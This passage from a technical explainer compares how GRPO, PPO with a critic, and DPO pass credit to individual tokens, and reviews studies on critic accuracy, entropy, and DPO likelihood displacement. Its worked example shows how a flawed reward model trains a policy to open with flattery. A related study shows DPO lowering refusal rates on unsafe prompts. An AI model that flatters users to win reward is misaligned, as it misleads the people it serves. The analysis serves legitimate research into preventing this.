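| F, wrong | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −0.73 |
| Plain, right | 4 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2 | +0.73 |
| Plain, wrong | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.21 |

If the program samples only the first response, F and the right answer both get +2.5, although their true advantages are 0.5 and 2. L also gets +2.5, but this has no effect because L's probability is already 1. In two of the four responses, the update moves the opener's probability in the wrong direction. For example, when F comes before a wrong answer, the update makes F less likely.

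Averaging over many responses fixes this. F's multiplier is +2.5 half the time and −1.5 half the time, which averages 0.5, while a right answer's is +2.5 or +1.5, which averages 2. The answer's effect is obvious almost at once, but the opener's takes longer to see because F's multiplier is always 2 points above or below its mean. That mean is two standard errors above zero only after about 64 responses that open with F.

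The remaining 0.5 comes from the reward model, which adds a point for F. Averaging over more samples removes credit that a token gets by chance, but it can't correct this kind of error in the scores. The judge ignores openers, so scores that matched the judge would have been 4, 0, 4 and 0. F would then have received +2 with a right answer and −2 with a wrong one, and its average credit would have been zero.

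### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A program doesn't know the average score for a prompt in advance and has to estimate it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe two ways to do this in REINFORCE. One is a running average of all the scores seen in training. The other is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

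$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of the tokens it applies to, as the proof above requires.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to train a maths model on 64 sampled solutions per question. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

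$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this number. For the four tomato responses the standard deviation is 2.06, which gives the last column of the table.

Subtracting the group's average is harmless because, for a group of $k$ responses, it gives RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(k-1)/k$. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it also suits reward models trained on comparisons. It removes the arbitrary constant in their scores for each prompt.

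Dividing by the standard deviation does change the credit, because it magnifies whatever score differences remain once the ones that matter are gone. Averaged over the table, F's GRPO advantage is 0.24. Now suppose the policy has learned to answer correctly every time but still opens with F half the time. A typical group of four then scores 5, 4, 5 and 4, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, and F's advantage is 1. That is roughly four times as large, although the reward model still adds one point for F and the true advantage is still 0.5.

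The same thing happens with checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the division inflates advantages in lopsided groups. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets −2.65, whereas in an even split, each answer gets +1 or −1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, with large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. A rise in the success rate from 98% to 99% then counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") omits the division.

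Developers who train on checkable answers often discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since these offer no contrast. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this distorts the credit in the groups that remain. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and samples answers in groups of four, the remaining groups have an average success rate of 29%. This makes the baseline too high, so right answers to hard problems get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it. The problem should matter less with reward models, whose scores rarely tie.

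### PPO's value function

To remove the noise within each response, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the *value function* or *critic*, to predict the final score from unfinished text. Its estimate is $\hat V$.

During training, the critic's target for every partial version of a response is that response's final score. The critic can still learn different values for them because similar openings occur in responses with different scores, and the best prediction is the average of those scores. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for omitting the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and accurate values for all the earlier tokens are hard to learn when only the last token receives a score.

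PPO turns the critic's estimates into advantages in two steps. First it calculates how much the estimate changed at each token, counting any reward that arrived there:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the score at the last token and zero before it (apart from the KL penalty), and the value after the last token is zero. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) then adds up the changes from token $t$ onwards, with a discount λ between 0 and 1:

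$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At λ = 1, the sum equals $R-\hat V(s_t)$, the final score minus the estimate just before the token. At λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. Values in between can heavily discount later changes in long texts. For example, at λ = 0.95, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%.

For the response with F and the right answer, the true values are 2.5 at the start, 3 after F and 5 after the answer. The table shows the credit computed with those values, and with a critic whose only error is a value of 4 after F.

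| Critic and setting | Credit for F | Credit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correct critic, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Correct critic, λ = 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Value after F too high by 1, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Value after F too high by 1, λ = 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

At λ = 0, a correct critic gives the true advantages from a single response, but the faulty critic moves a point of credit from the answer to the opener in every response that opens with F. At λ = 1, the same error lowers the credit of right and wrong answers after F by the same amount, so it acts as a baseline and cancels on average.

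The changes $\delta_t$ are rewards shaped with $\hat V$ as the potential. Shaping doesn't change advantages as long as the algorithm counts all later rewards in full. A λ below 1 discounts later rewards, which lets the critic's errors affect the credit.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's dataset of human helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ fell. They argue this is because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes noise a smaller problem than in other uses of reinforcement learning, so reducing it isn't worth the added bias. They didn't measure the critic's accuracy, and a poor critic would produce the same pattern.

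REINFORCE-style training, which drops the critic and treats the whole response as a single action, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across the datasets and models tested. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the update still matches, on average, the one that the true token advantages would give.

### Dividing by length

The policy gradient adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a response. GRPO in its original form averages them instead, dividing by the response's length before it averages over the group:

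$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}(\dots)\qquad\text{or, per token,}\qquad \frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}(\dots)$$

With the first formula, each token of a wrong answer with an advantage of −1.21 gets a weight of −0.0121 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.0030 if it is 400 tokens long. Dividing by length therefore weakens both the penalty per token for long wrong answers and the reinforcement per token for long right ones. This explains why Yang and colleagues describe the division as a bias towards short responses, while *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, warns that it can make incorrect responses longer and longer.

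Dividing by response length can also break the cancellation that makes equal credit work. If the scores again match the judge, right answers are 2 points above average and wrong ones 2 points below, whatever the opener. If all responses are 100 tokens long, except that wrong answers after F run to 400, the F token gets +0.02 in right responses and −0.005 in wrong ones, an average of +0.0075. The plain opener gets +0.02 and −0.02, an average of zero. The policy learns to flatter because its wrong answers after F are longer, even though neither the judge nor the reward model scores flattery higher.

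The second formula, used by the GRPO variant DAPO, avoids this by weighting every token in the group equally. Long responses therefore have more total influence, as they do in the policy gradient. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries have adopted this formula, including TRL, verl and slime. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by each response's length.

### How good are the value estimates?

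The best measurements come from mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the value of a partial solution is the chance that the policy will go on to solve the problem. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) estimated this chance by having the policy finish each partial solution 256 times, then compared the results with the estimates of PPO's critic.

The critic estimated values poorly. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65%. For most of training, it picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point about as often as random guessing would. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had partly memorised early steps, which resemble the training data, and generalised poorly to later steps, which vary more.

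A standard check did not reveal any of this. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in final results, which developers would normally take as a sign of good training. One likely reason is that a critic can score well on this check by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell good steps from bad ones within the same solution, which is what assigning credit requires.

VinePPO estimates values without a critic. At each reasoning step, it samples nine fresh continuations from the text so far and uses their average result as the value. Tokens within a step share one advantage. These estimates were accurate 70% to 90% of the time, and VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both test sets. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 to 9 times fewer updates and in less time overall. Since only the value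 estimates differed between PPO and VinePPO, the results are good evidence that better token credit helps.

Critics had not improved much by late 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a standard PPO critic's estimate moves in the same direction as the actual chance of success between two points in a solution. It did so 50.34% of the time at the start of training and 45.91% at the end. In one solution, the false claim that "the only solution is x=0" cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by 4.

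Their own critic builds on a formula for what a token reveals about success. If the result is simply right or wrong, Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit}V(s_{t+1})-\operatorname{logit}V(s_t)=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{ success})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{ failure})},$$

where logit is the log of the odds. A token raises the odds of success to the extent that it is more common in successes than in failures from the same point. If it appears in 60% of successes and 20% of failures, it triples the odds, so a 50% chance becomes 75%. The TPPO critic outputs one such increment per token and adds them up to get the value.

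| Average accuracy on mathematics tests (%) | GRPO | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

PPO's separate estimates for each token brought no benefit over GRPO's equal credit, as we'd expect if the critic barely tracks the solution. The reason TPPO did so much better is less clear. With the policy held fixed, its critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. The sign accuracy of its advantages improved much more, by 15 to 20 percentage points late in training. Those advantages use λ = 1, so they depend mainly on how close each estimate is to the true value. Much of the gain may therefore come from better baselines, and only a little from distinguishing between tokens.

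Neither paper tested a critic for human preferences, which must predict a reward model's score instead of a right-or-wrong result.

### Which tokens carry the update

Tokens that receive equal credit can still change by different amounts. Yang and colleagues proved that a token's gradient is roughly proportional to $1-\pi$, where π is its probability, so high-probability tokens contribute little. This is roughly appropriate, because a token's own advantage equals $1-\pi$ times the difference between its action value and the average for the alternatives. If scores run from 0 to 5, a token with probability 0.99 can't have an advantage above 0.05. GRPO may still multiply that token's gradient by 1.21, but the gradient is small enough to offset most of the excess.

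Most tokens are of this kind. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured the *entropy* at each position in over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). Entropy, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and grows as its probability spreads over more options. It was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. Entropy tended to be high at words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", and low at word endings and fragments of formulas.

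The researchers then trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on all tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results.

Experiments that swap tokens between models support the same conclusion. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a team at Alibaba let a base model write solutions and replaced some of its tokens with choices from the trained version. Replacing about 10% of the tokens matched the trained model's accuracy when the team replaced those that training had made much less likely. Accuracy rose far more slowly when the team replaced tokens at random.

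Researchers disagree about what to do with unlikely tokens. Yang and colleagues reduced their weight and improved results on logic puzzles, while the Alibaba team increased it and improved results on mathematics. The team also found that preventing the model from sampling its least likely tokens during training, even with a mild filter, hurt performance substantially. Some of the conflict may come from clipping, which removes more of the unlikely tokens the more often a program reuses a batch. If ρ is the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response, PPO and GRPO maximise

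$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, clipping means that a token that started at a probability of 0.1 gets no further upward push once it passes 0.12. Clipping never limits increases for a token that started at 0.9, because its probability would have to pass 1.08. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on human preferences, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time.

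All the experiments on selecting, replacing and reweighting tokens used checkable answers. With human preferences, a token can account for much of the update when it shouldn't. In the tomato example, the choice between F and the plain opener is a coin toss, which has an entropy of 0.69. The cutoff for the top fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' data was 0.672, so a program that trained only on tokens above that cutoff would still train on the flattering opener.

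## How does DPO pass a preference to tokens?

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) computes one weight for each preference pair. The update pushes every token of the preferred response up, and every token of the other response down, by that weight. The two pushes cancel up to the point where the responses first differ, so a token's credit depends on the other response in the pair.

### From scores to a loss

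Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solve it for the score:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

Anyone who had the best policy could therefore work out a response's score from how much likelier the response had become, apart from the constant $Z(x)$. That constant is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

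$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the *implicit reward* $\hat r$ in place of the reward model's score. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)-\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\Big].$$

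The factor in front of the bracket is the pair's weight. It equals β/2 at the first update, when the policy still matches the reference policy and all implicit rewards are zero. The weight falls to 0.12β when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88β when it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

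### Shared words before and after the split

Suppose both responses in a pair open with the flattering F, and one goes on to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. F is then the same token in the same state, so it appears once in each sum and contributes exactly zero. The first difference is in the answer, and DPO directs the push there without a value function. GRPO would raise F in one response and lower it in the other by amounts that need not match. (F's probability can still move a little under DPO, because updates to other tokens change parameters that F shares.)

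A word that appears in both texts after they diverge does not cancel. If the explanation L follows both answers, DPO pushes L's probability up after the right answer and down after the wrong one. That is reasonable in the constructed example, where L helps only after a right answer, but DPO would do the same to a word that was equally good in both places. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a rejected response often contains valid facts and correct intermediate calculations, which DPO penalises along with the mistake.

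### Six comparisons about a tomato

The four equally likely responses from the GRPO example make six pairs. L always follows, so it again receives no gradient. Suppose a reward model labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. All six pairs have the same weight at the first update, so counting pushes is enough. A pair counts +1 for F if the response with F beats one with the plain opener, −1 if it loses, and 0 if both responses have the same opener. The count for the right answer works the same way, with both openers pooled.

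| Preferred response | Other response | Lead in score | Push on F | Push on the right answer | Average size of a push with Bradley–Terry labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, right | F, wrong | 4 | 0 | +1 | 0.96 |
| F, right | Plain, right | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| F, right | Plain, wrong | 5 | +1 | +1 | 0.99 |
| Plain, right | F, wrong | 3 | −1 | +1 | 0.91 |
| F, wrong | Plain, wrong | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.46 |
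| Plain, right | Plain, wrong | 4 | 0 | +1 | 0.96 |
| **Total** | | | **+2** | **+4** | |

DPO pushes the right answer only twice as hard as flattery, although the reward model scores it four times as high and the policy gradient pushes it four times as hard.

The discrepancy arises even with error-free labels, because they record the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. If flattery were worth 0.01 points instead of 1, the order of the four responses would not change. DPO would still push towards the right answer by 4 and towards flattery by 2, while the policy gradient would favour the right answer over flattery by 400 to 1.

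Labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model restore much of the lost information. The average net push is then the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 2σ(d) − 1 for a lead of $d$ (last column). F now gets 0.46 + 0.99 − 0.91 + 0.46, or about 1.0, and the right answer gets about 3.8. When the leads are small, 2σ(d) − 1 is close to d/2, so the pushes are nearly proportional to the differences in score and the ratio approaches 4 to 1.

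DPO also has no stopping point when the labels are error-free, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards widens. The policy therefore keeps moving away from the reference policy until the developer ends the run. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, the gaps settle at the true differences in score.

If the constructed human judge, who ignores openers, labelled the pairs directly, F would not get the mistaken point that the reward model adds. The judge would choose at random in the two pairs with different openers and equally good answers. F would win one of the other two comparisons and lose the other, and its average push would be zero. But preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and the two random choices would then push F by +2 a quarter of the time and by −2 another quarter.

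### The implicit token reward

After training, one can ask what the policy has come to treat as good or bad, token by token. The implicit reward of a response is a sum, and each token's share of it is the *implicit token reward*, β times the log of the ratio between the token's new and old probabilities. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show what this share equals when the policy is the best one for some set of token rewards $r$:

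$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy, after subtracting the cost of the KL penalty. When only the finished response earns a reward, it is

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\mid y\text{ continues }s\big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive the identity from the best policy, which chooses each token in proportion to its old probability times $e^{(r+V^*(s_{t+1}))/\beta}$. Dividing by $e^{V^*(s_t)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and taking logs gives the identity.

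The right-hand side is the token reward after shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. DPO produces this same reward from any of the three sets in the earlier table, because probabilities must add up to one. That constraint determines which of the equivalent rewards DPO uses, but it adds no information about what the judge liked.

For the four tomato responses, with Bradley–Terry labels and unlimited data, the implicit token rewards would be:

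| Choice | Very large β | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Plain opener | −0.5 | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Right answer | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | −3.33 | −3.93 |

With a very large β, these are the ordinary advantages under the reference policy. At every β, F is 1 point above the plain opener and the right answer is 4 points above the wrong one. But the values for F and the right answer converge as β shrinks, because a probability can't exceed one. A token whose probability started at 0.5 can have an implicit reward of at most 0.69β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a map of the implicit rewards in the best response would show flattery and the right answer as equally good. Implicit rewards have no lower limit, so bad choices show up far more clearly on such a map than good ones.

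Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO's implicit token rewards could locate mistakes. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The token rewards singled out the two false statements and changed little elsewhere. They identified the second error even though the first was already in the model's context. Rafailov and colleagues call the result qualitative. It rests on one main example and a few more in an appendix, with errors the researchers planted themselves. It shows that DPO can learn to locate a mistake from whole-response labels, but not how often it does so.

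However, Hongzhan Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that implicit rewards can give disproportionate importance to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) suggest in *Se-DPO* that such noise comes from the early stages of training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO on 2,000 pairs and tracked 200 samples across 15 checkpoints. The 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards, positive or negative, overlapped by only 56% between early and late training, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Implicit rewards fluctuated most where the reference policy was least certain of the next token.

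Zhao and colleagues also report an overlap of 33.6%, but for a different quantity in a separate run. Their method multiplies each token's implicit reward by a weight that a small network learns during training, and 33.6% is the overlap between the top fifth of tokens by that weight early in training and the top fifth at the end. Some change is inevitable in both cases, since all implicit rewards start at zero and the earliest differences are partly noise. The measurements show that a token's apparent importance depends on when in training it is measured, but they don't show that the later ranking is closer to what judges cared about.

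The implicit reward may also depend too much on particular words. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with ordinary reward models that can use the same data, loss and starting model. The implicit reward relied more on superficial token-level cues and often generalised worse when the wording changed.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

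The gradient pushes up the probability of the preferred response, but in practice that probability often falls during DPO, along with that of the other response. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between them. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that describe it.

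In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argued that some decline should be expected. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's own responses, equals −β times a KL divergence, so this average can't be positive. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so the average for those responses has to fall. In their experiments, the decline disappeared when they skipped the fine-tuning. But Razin, Malladi and colleagues later found displacement in models that had skipped it too, so there must be other causes.

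One cause is that the two responses share parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is the step size times the pair's weight. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much raising one response also raises the other. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 4 and the product is 1.5, the preferred response loses 0.5C and the other loses 2.5C. The gap widens by 2C, as DPO intends, but both responses become less likely. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which leads to this outcome. With the sizes reversed, both responses become more likely, which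 is a problem if the rejected one is unsafe.

They also worked out which tokens become less likely. Take two responses that differ in a single word, and assume that an update at any position carries over fully to the same position in the other response. To a first approximation, words before the difference don't change, and the preferred word at the difference becomes likelier. Shared words after it become less likely in the preferred response if they were already likelier there than in the rejected one. For example, suppose each later word has a probability of 0.8 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the other, with only one alternative. Each one then loses 0.08 units of log-probability in the preferred response. If the two differing words started out equally likely, the preferred one gains 1 unit, so 13 shared words are enough to make the whole response less likely. In the tomato example,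 comparing a right and a wrong answer after the same opener could make L less likely after A, where it is worth 2 points.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, which they trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. It became less likely when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". In a version with shared words on both sides of the sentiment word, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for the shared words were much more alike, in some cases almost identical. So training credited the deciding word as intended but made the words around it less likely.

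But displacement can also happen when the responses share no words. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

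Their explanation starts from how a model scores each possible next word, which is by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. The update moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the other word's. Suppose the vectors lie on a single line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the state by −1 − (−2) = +1, which changes the three scores by −2, −1 and +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Yuan and colleagues had proved that the preferred word becomes more likely when responses are one word long, but they kept the internal state fixed and trained only the last layer.

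Displacement can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. Although DPO gave every token of the preferred refusals a positive coefficient, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

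"Unintentional Unalignment" traces the drop in preferred responses' probability during DPO training to pairs whose responses look alike to the model. Its CHES score sums the model's hidden states over each response, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. In experiments on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits separating the two texts, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, was not a useful predictor of these changes. For refusal training, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the model from refusing less often.

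Neither account does much to explain where the lost probability goes in longer texts. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute this shift to the softmax function. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update pushes down only the last one. If the logits move independently and the step size is 1, the new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains probability from all the others, including two that the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* and show that it is strongest when the penalised token was already unlikely, as is typical in rejected responses that a person or another model wrote. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the preferred one.

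Where the two responses first differ, DPO pushes the preferred token up and the rejected token down in the same state, and the squeezing terms in the two pushes cancel. After that point, it penalises the rejected tokens in states that the preferred response never reaches, so nothing there directly offsets the squeeze. The pair's weight shrinks as the policy learns to tell the responses apart, which should reduce the squeeze, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that also process images, finds that the weight often shrinks too little when the rejected response is easy to recognise.

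An experiment by Dutulescu and colleagues suggests that much of the harm from DPO comes from penalizing the wrong tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with a range of values for β and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks. With ordinary DPO, the model did best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. When they reduced the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resembled those of preferred responses, the model did not collapse and did best at 0.002.

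How much displacement matters depends on the task. Razin, Malladi and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so the displaced probability may mostly go to equally good responses there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct. A common remedy adds a loss term that rewards the likelihood of the preferred response. In the refusal experiment, this also stopped the refusal rate from falling, though filtering the pairs raised the rate more. The extra term pushes up the probability of every preferred token, including F, and this push does not cancel when both responses open the same way.

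### The algorithms side by side

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues, like many developers, had the model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. With the four tomato responses, this method leaves only "F, right" against "Plain, wrong". The two differ in every feature that raises the reward model's score, so flattery gets as much credit as the right answer.

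The table shows the credit each algorithm gives to F and to the right answer A at the starting policy, using the reward model's scores. The middle columns are for one update involving the response "F, right". The last two columns give the average credit over the four responses or, for DPO, the total over the pairs. The units differ between algorithms, so only the ratios are comparable.

| Algorithm | F, one update | A, one update | F, overall | A, overall |
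|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, average score as baseline | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| GRPO | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| PPO, correct critic, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| PPO, correct critic, λ = 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| DPO, all six pairs, Bradley–Terry labels | −1, 0 or 1 | −1, 0 or 1 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| DPO, all six pairs, error-free labels | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 4 |
| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

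## Does weighting tokens unequally improve DPO?

Weighting tokens unequally usually improves DPO's benchmark scores. Seven methods published between 2024 and 2026 do this, and each has beaten plain DPO or a close variant in at least one comparison. The scores are much weaker evidence that these methods assign credit to the tokens that made one response better than the other.

Most of these methods give each token a positive weight $c_t$ and replace DPO's gap between the two implicit rewards with

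$$\hat\Delta=\sum_t c^w_t\,\hat r^w_t-\sum_t c^l_t\,\hat r^l_t,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the implicit token reward and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the rejected response. DPO sets every weight to 1. A weight multiplies the push on its token, so it changes the strength of the push but never its direction. The flattering opener F still becomes likelier when it appears only in the preferred response.

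Unequal weights also disturb two cancellations that DPO relies on. If both responses open with F, DPO pushes F up and down equally, so the pushes cancel. If F instead has a weight of 1 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the rejected one, 40% of the push towards flattery remains. The normalising constants also stop cancelling, because each token now has its own constant, which depends on the text before it. Zhao et al. and Dutulescu et al. both acknowledge that their losses no longer correspond exactly to the KL-penalised problem.

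### Rewards from other models or from rewriting prompts

TIS-DPO, which Aiwei Liu and colleagues published in 2024, bases each token's weight on the gap between the probabilities that two contrasting models assign it. Dutulescu and colleagues tested a version in which one model was trained with ordinary DPO and the other with DPO on reversed labels. It averaged slightly higher than DPO on their 11 benchmarks, at 41.34 against 41.02. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also measured small gains over DPO, of 0.4 and 0.6 points on two models, and found that TIS-DPO's responses varied less than those of any other method they compared.

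TGDPO needs only one extra model, which the developer trains beforehand with ordinary DPO. If $\tilde r_t$ is that model's implicit reward for a token, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, set

$$c^w_t=1+\alpha\tilde r_t,\qquad c^l_t=1-\alpha\tilde r_t.$$

With α = 0.5, a token with a reward of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. If the token is in an opening that both responses share, the difference of 0.4 raises its probability, so the second model strengthens whatever tendencies the first one learned there, good or bad. A token with a negative reward in a preferred response still has a positive weight, so training raises its probability more gently, although Zhu and colleagues write that it becomes less likely. They also drop the normalising constants, arguing that these don't depend on the policy being trained. This is harmless for a single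 pair, but over a whole dataset the constants affect how strongly each pair influences training, so dropping them can change which policy is best.

T-REG gets its token rewards from the reference policy itself. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, prompt the model to rewrite a response, once to make it better and once to make it worse. They don't need the rewrites, only the probability of each original token under the two prompts:

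$$\tilde r_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid\text{better},y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid\text{worse},y_{<t})}\right)-0.5.$$

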